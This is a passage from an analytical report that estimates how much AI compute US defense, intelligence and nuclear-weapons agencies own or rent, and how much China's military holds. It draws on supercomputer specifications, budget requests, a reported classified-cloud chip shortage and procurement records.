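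Some defense work runs on clusters that the government doesn't own. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, has a cluster of 256 H100s called the Federal AI Sandbox, according to OODA Loop's *Securing the Future*. The cluster belongs to MITRE, so it falls outside the government-owned tier, but it has more than half as much AI compute as all the Pentagon research machines in the table combined.

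### El Capitan

El Capitan is in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Secure Computing Facility and mainly serves the program that simulates nuclear weapons. The laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, each of which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor in one package. The same page lists 11,520 nodes, which at four chips per node would make 46,080 chips, or 3 percent more, but the published core count matches the lower figure.

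An MI300A can do about 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and an H100 can do about 1,979 trillion. The calculation is therefore:

1,961 ÷ 1,979 = 0.991 H100e per chip

44,544 × 0.991 ≈ 44,100 H100e

Using 16-bit speeds gives almost exactly the same answer.

That was about 0.2 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and 0.28 percent of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates were operating by then. El Capitan has also fallen further behind the largest commercial sites, from 44 percent of the capacity of the largest AI cluster in November 2024 to 6 percent of the capacity of the largest site by March 2026.

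El Capitan's chip count is public, so it can be used to check the methods for estimating secret machines. Epoch AI lists the machine's power capacity as 35 megawatts and its maximum cost as $600 million. The power conversion for Blackwell sites gives an estimate of 21,000 to 35,000 H100e, and the price of complete server racks gives 27,000 to 34,000. Both estimates are too low, partly because AMD's chip was unusually cheap for its 8-bit speed. An estimate for a secret site based only on power or cost could easily be off by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

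### Why a high TOP500 rank says little about AI

El Capitan is one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It reached 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 quintillion operations a second, on the test used to rank computers on the TOP500 list, according to HPE's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. In that test, a computer solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

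Simulating an explosion requires 64-bit precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so AI developers train and run them mostly at 16 bits or fewer. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who left a national laboratory's computing center for Microsoft, lists 64-bit arithmetic as one of the few needs that still distinguish scientific computing from computing in industry.

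Two machines can have similar TOP500 scores but very different AI capacity. Frontier, an open-science machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, scored about 1.35 exaflops, and El Capitan scored a third higher. But El Capitan has six times Frontier's AI capacity, 44,100 H100e compared with 7,300. El Capitan's chips do about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic in total, and they run twice as fast at 8 bits, while Frontier's older chips run no faster.

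The Navy's Narwhal is a more extreme case. When the Navy ordered Narwhal, it announced that the machine would have ranked among the 25 most capable computers in the world. Narwhal's 112 V100s provide 7 H100e, less than one standard server with eight H100s.

The TOP500 list also understates AI capacity. Many companies never submit their AI clusters, and newer AI chips are slower at the 64-bit arithmetic used for the ranking. Nvidia's B300 has the AI capacity of 2.5 H100e but does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second. A million B300s would have more than 50 times El Capitan's AI capacity and still score below it on the TOP500 test.

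### Los Alamos and Sandia

The other weapons laboratories have much less AI compute than Livermore. Los Alamos's main AI machine, Venado, has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, which each combine an H100-class GPU with a CPU. Nvidia says Venado was installed in 2024, while the laboratory says 2025. Crossroads, which Los Alamos uses for classified simulations, is important to the weapons program but has no AI accelerators, so it adds nothing to this count. Sandia's El Dorado uses the same chips as El Capitan but has only about 1,500 of them.

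Los Alamos has ordered two replacement supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. Mission will take over the classified work from Crossroads, and Vision will serve open science. Nvidia expects both to be operational in 2027, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) lists full deployment for 2027 and 2028.

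Neither has published its number of GPUs. NVIDIA gives only the number of standalone CPUs in Mission, 2,300. Los Alamos expects each Rubin GPU to have more than 12 times the AI performance of a Hopper GPU in Venado. At that ratio, about 3,700 Rubins would match El Capitan. However, the laboratory doesn't specify the numerical precision behind the ratio. Chip makers often quote the performance of new chips at 4 bits, so the ratio at 8 bits may be lower.

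The first part of Mission, called Starlight, is due late in 2026. It has two racks, apparently with 72 Rubin GPUs each. That would be 144 GPUs, or up to about 1,700 H100e.

### Energy Department machines for open science

The Department of Energy also owns large supercomputers that, like Summit, serve civilian researchers and so don't count as military compute. Tuolumne is harder to classify, since its users include scientific researchers, but this count includes it because it belongs to a weapons laboratory. Removing it would lower the total by 4,600 H100e.

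Adding the two largest open-science machines would nearly double the central total, from 67,000 to about 128,000 H100e. Frontier would add 7,300. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has 63,744 Intel GPUs and would add about 54,000 at Intel's rated speeds. At those speeds Aurora has more AI compute than El Capitan, although software rarely gets close to them.

The department's planned machines matter more. Argonne is working with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox, which should have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs (about 25,000 H100e), and Solstice, which should have 100,000 (about 250,000 H100e). The American Institute of Physics reported that Equinox should be finished in 2026 but that Solstice had no completion date. Oak Ridge planned to install an AI machine called Lux in early 2026, followed by a larger one called Discovery, which is to use AMD's upcoming MI430X chips (Oak Ridge National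 Laboratory, 2025).

Including Equinox and Solstice would bring the total above 400,000 H100e, most of it for civilian science. Calling all of the Energy Department's compute "military" would then overstate the military share about sixfold. A government could move a civilian machine to weapons work in an emergency, but until it does, the machine is better counted as claimable.

### The National Security Agency's own sites

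The biggest uncertainty is the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. It built a 65-megawatt data center in Bluffdale, Utah, and planned another of about 60 megawatts at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency doesn't disclose what chips either site holds.

In Epoch AI's cluster data, 100,000 H100s need about 143 megawatts. At that rate, the two NSA sites could run about 87,000 H100s if they did nothing else, but they surely do a lot of other work. The agency planned both sites years before today's chatbots existed, to store and search intercepts and break codes. Much of that work suits other kinds of processors.

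The NSA's trouble running the newest ChatGPT models in the spring of 2026 is also evidence that the agency didn't have a large stock of modern chips. But it could still have had thousands of H100s, which can be air-cooled, and lacked what the newest models needed.

A reasonable central guess is that AI chips use an eighth of the power at the two sites, which would be enough to run about 11,000 H100e. If they use half, the total would be about 44,000 H100e, as much as El Capitan. Both fractions are judgments, and no public document supports a precise one. These estimates exclude capacity that the NSA rents from companies.

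### Did any agency have 20,000 GPUs?

In late 2024 Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued on OODA Loop that the government had no cluster of 20,000 or more GPUs. He added that, based on public information, neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies ran a cluster "of significant size at all," though he acknowledged that secret ones might exist. He proposed either a single cluster of 400,000 GPUs or 20,000 GPUs for each military service and major intelligence agency, at a cost of about $16 billion.

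The claim was wrong even then if applied to the whole government. Frontier had 37,632 GPUs from 2022, though they were equal to only 7,300 H100e. Aurora, whose 63,744 GPUs were all installed by mid-2023, exceeded the threshold in both GPU count and H100e.

The narrower claim about the Pentagon holds up well. Two years later, the Pentagon research machines in the table have about 1,500 GPUs in total, and more than a third of those are T4s or graphics cards. A single cluster of 20,000 GPUs would have about 13 times as many. The program's 64-bit total leaves little room for a cluster that size in its restricted systems.

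Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can confirm or refute that they own a cluster of 20,000 H100s. Going by Epoch AI's data, one would cost about $720 million and need 29 megawatts, less than half the power of the NSA's Utah site. The NSA could have built such a cluster, but its problems in 2026 make that less likely.

Gourley's comparison also leaves out rented capacity. An agency could use more than 20,000 GPUs in a classified cloud without owning any of them.

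### The total for owned compute

The low estimate counts only installed or scheduled machines with known chip numbers. The central and high estimates add allowances for the rest.

| H100e, late 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories' installed machines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Starlight, if it has arrived | 0 | 0 | 1,700 |
| Pentagon research machines with known counts | 360 | 360 | 360 |
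| Other military and intelligence clusters | 0 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| NSA sites | 0 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| **Total** | **53,000** | **67,000** | **109,000** |

The allowance for other clusters covers Flyer, the Army systems, restricted machines, and anything the services or smaller intelligence agencies bought for themselves. Federal contract data give a rough check on its size. Of the $7.2 billion in AI contracts that Denford and colleagues found, only 2 percent, or $144 million, fell outside the two industry codes for services. If agencies had spent all of that $144 million on complete server racks, they would have bought 6,500 to 8,200 H100e. Contracts that don't mention AI could have paid for more, so the high estimate uses 10,000 H100e.

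Uncertainty about the NSA's computers accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the low and high totals. One reliable chip count from Utah or Fort Meade could narrow the range a great deal, while better information about Starlight or the Pentagon's research machines would barely change it.

In the low case, the compute that US defense and intelligence agencies own equals 0.13 percent of the 42 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of September 2026. The share is 0.16 percent in the central case and 0.26 percent in the high case. If the world total were 28 million, the smallest plausible figure, the share in the high case would still be only 0.4 percent.

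## Estimating the classified cloud that US intelligence agencies and forces rent

US intelligence agencies and armed forces probably rent about 30,000 H100e that companies reserve for secret work, though the figure could be as low as 5,000 or as high as 150,000. This estimate is much less certain than the one for owned compute, because no cloud company has published a chip count for a classified data center, as has been done for El Capitan. It relies mostly on a chip shortage that officials described to reporters, the money available to fix it, and the amount of text that the Pentagon's AI models process.

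### Why commercial racks can't switch to secret work

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is the highest for unclassified data, and GenAI.mil runs at this level (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Level 6 covers data up to Secret. "Level 7" is "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

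Unlike in an ordinary cloud, customers of a secret network cannot connect over the internet, and the provider cannot shift spare capacity among them. The hardware has to sit in a building cleared for the data, and only cleared staff can run it. The most sensitive intelligence also requires a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a sealed space for storing and analyzing secrets. Government officials must accredit, or approve, each facility and system for a particular level of secrecy before it can be used.

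To convert a commercial data hall, a provider would therefore have to secure the building, isolate the network, find cleared staff and then wait for approval. Moving the servers into an existing classified building doesn't help if that building lacks the power or cooling. Accreditation can take a long time even for an experienced provider. Amazon worked with two defense security agencies over multiple years to develop its Secret cloud for contractors, according to MeriTalk.

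The separation also makes classified chips less useful than the same number of commercial ones. An idle server in a Secret region can't run a Top Secret job, so each network needs its own spare capacity and copy of every model.

### The providers and their contracts

Amazon is the main provider of classified AI computing. It opened a Secret region in 2017, after its first Top Secret region, and has since added a western region at each classification level.

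In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM for its Commercial Cloud Enterprise contract. The Pentagon's equivalent, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, has since December 2022 let Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total, including work on classified networks. That ceiling is unrelated to the intelligence agencies' later request for $9 billion of chips.

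According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put commercial AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. Oracle joined later the same day.

The eight agreements could involve fewer than eight new sets of military chips, because some of the companies run clouds while others mainly develop models, and one cloud region could host models from several of them. The War Department announcement commits the companies to "provide resources" for deploying their products but gives no chip counts or contract values.

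Changing models need not change the amount of hardware either, since a server that ran Claude in the spring may be running another company's model now. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

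### The Grace Blackwell shortage

The best evidence about the size of the classified cloud is a shortage of Grace Blackwells, which combine Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor. The shortage hampered the CIA's and NSA's use of the newest versions of ChatGPT in the spring of 2026, and current and former officials told the New York Times that other agencies on classified cloud networks were also short of the hardware.

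Even with immediate funding, Amazon and other providers would have needed significant time to build suitable data centers. The agencies could have moved some problems to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that doing so might expose secrets.

The NSA could also work around the shortage by running Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on the previous generation of chips, though it runs more efficiently on the new ones. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the agency keep using Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. In August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the NSA was testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks.

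More chips alone would not have given the NSA access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the agency, which needed a separate agreement.

The White House refused to discuss the shortage and dismissed the leaks as unverified. The officials who described it were anonymous, and some may have wanted to build support for the spending. But the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said publicly that month that "compute is a bottleneck," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. He said the department was looking for more capacity at every classification level.

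### Where the $9 billion went

In May the $9 billion request for chips still needed Congress's approval, while the administration was already moving the $800 million from other uses.

At the commercial prices used for the earlier conversions, $9 billion would pay for new data centers with 180,000 to 225,000 H100e, about three times what US defense, intelligence and nuclear weapons agencies own. The $800 million would pay for 16,000 to 20,000 H100e in new data centers, or for 36,000 to 46,000 in complete racks if suitable buildings already existed. The actual numbers would be lower because classified construction costs more and only part of the $9 billion was for sites that could support Grace Blackwells.

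Little public information is available for the period after May. On June 24 the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, mainly because of the war with Iran. The request included $12.1 billion for classified programs, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, considered this classified funding far more than the war required. Its *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* attributes $1 billion to wartime intelligence work and assumes the rest would fund other classified purchases and intelligence activities.

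That leaves $11.1 billion, enough to contain the whole $9 billion chip request. The request could plausibly be part of it. The Boston Globe's *Pentagon reportedly seeks more than $200 billion for Iran war* (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had pushed in March for intelligence money in the war package. But nobody has publicly linked the chip request to that line.

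The House voted 216 to 214 on July 22 to adopt a $95 billion budget plan for the Iran war and other priorities. ABC7 Los Angeles' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) called it a "long-shot effort", and the vote alone did not release any money.

The chip money could instead be in the regular 2027 budget, where it would be just as hard to find. Forecast International's *Iran War Supplemental Deepens FY27 Budget Uncertainty* (2026) counts $98.7 billion of classified funding in the Pentagon's original request. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a separate request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and much of the NSA, but leaves the details to a classified annex. The Senate's 2027 defense bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion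 for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. A $9 billion purchase would be less than 1 percent of that.

Rented computing may also compete with other military needs for money. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the Pentagon buys most AI software for its commands from operations and maintenance accounts, as it does other recurring services, and that the Iran war drained those accounts. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software and would benefit from the extra funding he wants. If commands also pay for cloud time from those accounts, a shortage could leave them unable to use chips that a provider has already installed.

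### What the shortage can and can't show

Nvidia sells Grace Blackwells in racks of 72 GPUs, and one rack equals about 180 H100e. Testing a new model takes one rack, or perhaps a few. If the classified networks had held tens of thousands of these chips in May, the agencies could surely have set aside enough for tests. The networks probably held no more than a couple of thousand H100e of Grace Blackwells, and possibly none.

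Like the NSA's own sites, the classified regions could still have held many older chips. Even 50,000 H100s in those regions would have been consistent with everything the officials said. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that it had at least enough older hardware to run one leading model. Amazon's own Trainium chips would also add to the total, but they wouldn't help an agency that wanted to use ChatGPT.

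A shortage also doesn't imply a small fleet. Anthropic was using more than a million H100e when it limited use of its chatbot at peak hours, because demand exceeded even that supply. The agencies' complaint is good evidence about one type of chip in one season, but weak evidence about anything else.

The situation may also have improved since then. In September, Michael said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and data system, had tried "newer versions" of ChatGPT and preferred them to Anthropic's model. By then, either suitable chips had reached the Pentagon's classified networks or OpenAI had supplied versions that could run on older chips.

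### Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts

Amazon's $50 billion plan for its government regions, announced in November 2025, is the largest known project of its kind. Amazon didn't give a chip count, but we can estimate the compute in H100e from either the spending or the 1.3 gigawatts of power.

| Basis | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Site power, central | 1.3 GW × 720,000 per GW | 940,000 |
| Site power, range | 1.3 GW × 600,000 to 1 million per GW | 780,000–1.3 million |
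| Cost of a new data center with chips | $50 billion ÷ $40,000–50,000 per H100e | 1–1.25 million |

The two methods roughly agree, so the finished project would hold about 1 million H100e if Amazon filled it entirely with AI chips from early 2026. That would be about 15 times the central estimate for all the AI compute the agencies own.

That number doesn't belong in a table of present military compute, because Amazon didn't plan to break ground until 2026 and data centers of this size usually take more than a year to build. According to Deseret News, the company hadn't disclosed the locations, the power sources or the period over which it would spend the money.

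The military wouldn't get all the capacity either. GovCloud is for unclassified work, and Amazon's examples of how agencies might use the new sites include drug discovery, energy and healthcare research. If GovCloud took half the power, the classified regions would have room for about 500,000 H100e. Amazon also describes the 1.3 gigawatts as "AI and supercomputing capacity", and some of the supercomputing would run on ordinary processors.

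At today's chip efficiency, defense and intelligence customers could therefore get at most one million H100e from this plan. Amazon will install many of the chips in later years, when each megawatt should support more H100e. A site that opened in 2028 could exceed the limit without using more power, though the world total would also have grown by then.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave announced a plan with Leidos, a large defense contractor, to run its commercial AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations, which CoreWeave can't easily do alone. The companies want to offer a classified cloud for training and running models, software for intelligence analysts, simulations of AI-driven cyberattacks, and links to units in the field.

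The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026) reports that the companies had not signed the definitive agreements the plan depends on. Deployment also depends on agencies' needs and federal funding, according to CoreWeave's filing. The plan therefore adds nothing to the current count.

CoreWeave's classified business could matter later because the company had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Even 1 percent of that fleet in accredited buildings would be 8,500 H100e, more than 20 times as much as the Pentagon's known research machines. But The Next Web expects the classified part of CoreWeave's business to be "tiny by comparison".

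### Turning 894 million tokens a day into chips

Stanley also gave a figure for demand when describing the Iran war, saying the Pentagon had seen "894 million tokens per day in agentic workflows". A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, and in an agentic workflow an AI model carries out a task over many steps. The figure can be converted into a rough number of chips.

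A language model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of its internal numbers that it uses for that token. Developers don't publish parameter counts for their strongest models, so assume 200 billion active parameters. Also assume 10 percent utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It's often low when a model writes text, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the calculation is:

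894 million ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 10,300 tokens a second

10,300 × 2 × 200 billion ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

4.1 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.10) ≈ 21 H100e

Demand during an air campaign is uneven, so the table also shows how many chips would be needed if peak demand is four times the average.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
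| Utilization | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| H100e for average demand | 2 | 21 | 210 |
| H100e for peak demand | 7 | 84 | 840 |

Even with every assumption chosen to raise the estimate, the agents that Stanley described would have needed fewer than 1,000 H100e. The low estimates are unrealistic for a large model, however, because the chips need enough memory to hold it. A model with 1.5 trillion total parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 19 H100s, or in practice three servers with eight each.

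Each separate network needs its own copies. If the Pentagon keeps six such models ready on both its Secret network and its more highly classified one, with a backup site for each, it needs 24 copies on 576 H100s. That is several times the number of chips needed to meet peak demand in the central estimate, so at this stage keeping models available may take more chips than the actual traffic does.

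Stanley's figure leaves out most of what a classified fleet might do. It covers only agents, so it excludes ordinary chatbot use and systems that pick out objects in satellite and drone images. It also excludes training, including adapting a commercial model to military data. The CIA and NSA have their own workloads, and searching intercepted messages could use far more tokens than helping staff officers. Long documents also require extra computation that the two-operations rule ignores.

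Demand may also have risen a lot since the spring. Even if it rose a hundredfold, meeting it would take only about 8,400 H100e at peak under the central assumptions.

GenAI.mil would add little even though it has many more users. The War Department reported that 1.3 million people had sent it "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. If they sent 50 million prompts of 5,000 tokens each, the average load was 1.7 billion tokens a day, or about 40 H100e. That load counts as shared compute. Usage could grow quickly if the tools improve. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil did not let him build agents and that he worked much faster at home with his own Claude subscription.

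### A range for dedicated compute

The estimate below covers classified cloud regions and the clusters that contractors reserve for defense work. Most of the entries are judgments, and the budget and token figures are mainly a check on whether those judgments are plausible.

| H100e, late 2026 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified regions, before the $800 million | 5,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |
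| Capacity added with the $800 million | 0 | 8,000 | 45,000 |
| Contractors' reserved clusters | 300 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| **Total** | **5,300** | **30,000** | **150,000** |

For the classified regions, the low case starts from about 1,000 H100e for the Pentagon's language models and adds four times that amount for the intelligence agencies, image analysis and training. In the central case, the agencies rent 20,000 H100e, which would cost $270 million to $450 million a year at commercial prices. That's at most 0.6 percent of the $81.9 billion intelligence budget request, and the armed forces would pay part of the cost from their own budgets. The high case would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. The government could afford that, but the high case would mean the agencies had a large stock of older chips that is missing from public accounts.

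The second row depends on how much of the $800 million had gone into chips that were running by December. The central case assumes about half the chips that the money would buy in new data centers. The high case assumes that providers already had suitable buildings and spent all the money on racks. It leaves out the $9 billion because a data center that Congress funded over the summer was unlikely to be running by then.

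For contractors, the low case is roughly MITRE's one public cluster of 256 H100s, treated here as reserved for defense although other federal agencies can use it. The higher figures allow for companies that keep classified computers on their own premises.

Some intelligence work still runs on hardware the agencies own. Amazon said in June that many of the agencies' workloads had yet to move to its cloud. As that work moves, dedicated compute could grow while owned compute shrinks, with little change in the combined total.

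In the central case, dedicated compute is about 0.07 percent of the 42 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of September 2026. The low case is 0.01 percent and the high case is 0.36 percent.

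## Estimating what China's military and security services hold

China's armed forces and intelligence agencies probably own about 18,000 H100e, around a quarter of what their American counterparts own, and Chinese companies may reserve another 20,000 for them. Both figures are mostly guesswork, because China has published no chip count for a military machine comparable to El Capitan and its procurement records usually list only a few chips at a time. The evidence is better for the country's total of about 2.5 million H100e, which is an upper limit on what the military could hold at home.

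### The national ceiling

Epoch AI does not say exactly how much of the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese buyers had officially acquired by the end of 2025 came from each supplier. But it found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Each company therefore probably supplied very roughly half a million H100e.

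Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling added another 660,000 H100e. Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024. Their estimate covers only that year, and news reports describe shipments worth billions of dollars in 2025. Even so, Epoch AI doubts smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American hyperscalers.

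Some restricted chips appear in public records. *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* (Baptista, 2026) is a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures. The projects built around restricted Nvidia chips were worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total. At the earlier price of $40,000 to $50,000 per H100e for a new data center, that would pay for 64,000 to 80,000 H100e, or about a tenth of the central smuggling estimate. Many of the projects are only plans. A site in Gansu province expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

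Forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 differ widely. The Hudson Institute testimony cites a forecast of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Huawei to make "millions of chips", according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Two million chips would equal 700,000 H100e if they were Ascend 910Bs, or about 1.5 million if they were the newer 910Cs. Differences in what forecasters count as a chip may explain part of the gap, since a 910C combines two processors in one package.

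Nvidia's sales in China are also disputed. The company says it is effectively shut out of the Chinese data center market, but the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia accounted for 34 percent of China's AI accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026.

| Millions of H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official purchases to the end of 2025 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled chips to the end of 2025 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
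| Huawei chips, January–September 2026 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| All other chips, January–September 2026 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.4** | **2.5** | **4.8** |

The central figure for Huawei assumes production of two million 910Bs a year. The last row before the total is a guess. The full range is probably too wide, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The central total is about 6 percent of the world's AI compute, down from about 9 percent at the end of 2025.

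### What military tenders ask for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many unclassified requests for bids, partly to reach commercial companies that don't normally supply it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these records for years. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records.

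In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used a larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, had a model translate them, and then checked a large subset by hand against the original Chinese. Most of the requests they examined had fairly small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. That looks more like experimentation than building large data centers.

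McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One PLA laboratory wanted 16 H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Another unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that could also provide V100s or A100s. Supplying 10 million core-hours in a year takes only about 1,140 processor cores.

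The broadest search for named chips is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, a company that collects data on Chinese businesses, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Specific accelerators appear in more than 540 of them, including the A100 in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but similar arithmetic speed.

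These are counts of records, so converting them to compute requires assuming a size for each order. At 16 chips per record, the A100s and A800s would come to 1,260 H100e and the H100s and H800s to 1,200. The other 218 records might add about 350 if their chips averaged a tenth of an H100. The total is about 2,800 H100e, or 6 percent of El Capitan. At 100 chips per record, the total would be nearly 18,000, but the orders with published quantities are much smaller than 100 chips.

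| Buyer | Chips named | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| PLA laboratory, 2025 | 16 H100, requested | 16 |
| Cyberspace Force unit, 2024 | 4 servers of A100s, requested | 10 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, 2025 | 8 A100, bought | 3 |
| Beihang University, 2026 | 4 A100 and 4 A800, bought | 3 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2026 | 2 H200, bought | 2 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, 2026 | 16 H200, 32 A100 and 8 A800, rented | 29 |

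The Cyberspace Force entry assumes eight chips per server, and the rental entry assumes one server for each contract that doesn't give a total. Together these orders come to about 63 H100e, which would fit in eight standard servers. In WireScreen's records, the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance, bought more American AI technology than any other branch of the PLA. The unit that ordered the servers wanted them to run hashcat, a password-cracking tool, so some of these chips may do little AI work.

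### What the records leave out

None of these datasets includes classified purchases. Probasco and colleagues also left out references to the individual requests they used, because the documents are sensitive and no longer available online, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Public records can also omit quantities. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a purchase by a blacklisted state computing center that was recorded only as one batch, which could mean one server or a whole cluster. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a purchase of servers, storage and Nvidia networking equipment for a Peking University medical center as "1 lot".

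Other gaps could make the total too high. WireScreen's records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not whether they did. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute that develops military supercomputers, failed to complete some of its purchases and had to list them again. A simple count of records could therefore include the same chips twice, or chips that never arrived.

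Searches for Nvidia products also miss much of what the PLA may buy from Huawei. Many of the requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed require Chinese technology, and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found military contracts awarded to companies that used Huawei's Ascend AI chips as a selling point. Nobody has published a count of Ascend chips in military tenders, which is probably the largest gap in the unclassified evidence.

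### The defense university and its Tianhe machines

The largest contract WireScreen found was for a 474-node cluster at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Digital China, a technology distributor, won the contract for 396 million yuan, or about $55 million. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the type or number of chips, but the price limits how many there could be.

Other Chinese universities recently paid about 257,000 yuan for an H100 and as little as 86,000 for an A100. If NUDT had spent the whole 396 million yuan on H100s at that price, it would have bought about 1,540. The same money would have bought 4,600 A100s, equivalent to 1,470 H100e, or, at the prices in the earlier conversion table, Huawei chips equivalent to 1,300 to 2,100 H100e. All these figures are too high for the actual cluster because the contract also had to cover other equipment. The cluster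 might have few accelerators or none.

Some newer projects at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) are very modest. *直接面向市场比价采购项目* (2026), a tender from its electronics college, describes a data center planned for the former book stacks of a 1981 library. Each floor has about 527 square meters and can bear only 250 to 300 kilograms per square meter, a poor fit for heavy AI racks. The 1,250-kilovolt-ampere substation outside could run about 870 H100s if it powered only AI servers.

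A college at the National University of Defense Technology planned to convert one floor first and add more server space later, according to the university's *信通楼数据中心基础条件改造一期工程设计服务* (2026). The plan covers only one college's building, so it is weak evidence about the university's largest machines, but it does show that a military data center can be quite ordinary.

The Tianhe supercomputers add little to the compute that China's military owns, although they are much better known. Tianhe-2's original accelerators could each do about 2 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so all 48,000 together could do less AI arithmetic than 100 H100s. NUDT replaced them with accelerators of its own design after the United States restricted sales of the originals.

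Its successor in Tianjin, usually called Tianhe-3, could be far more capable, but China hasn't entered it in the TOP500 list. If it can do 2 exaflops at 64 bits and four times as much at 16 bits, it would equal about 8,000 H100e. Like Tianhe-2, it is at a civilian national computing center, so its capacity is claimable unless the PLA has reserved part of it.

### Other defense-linked universities

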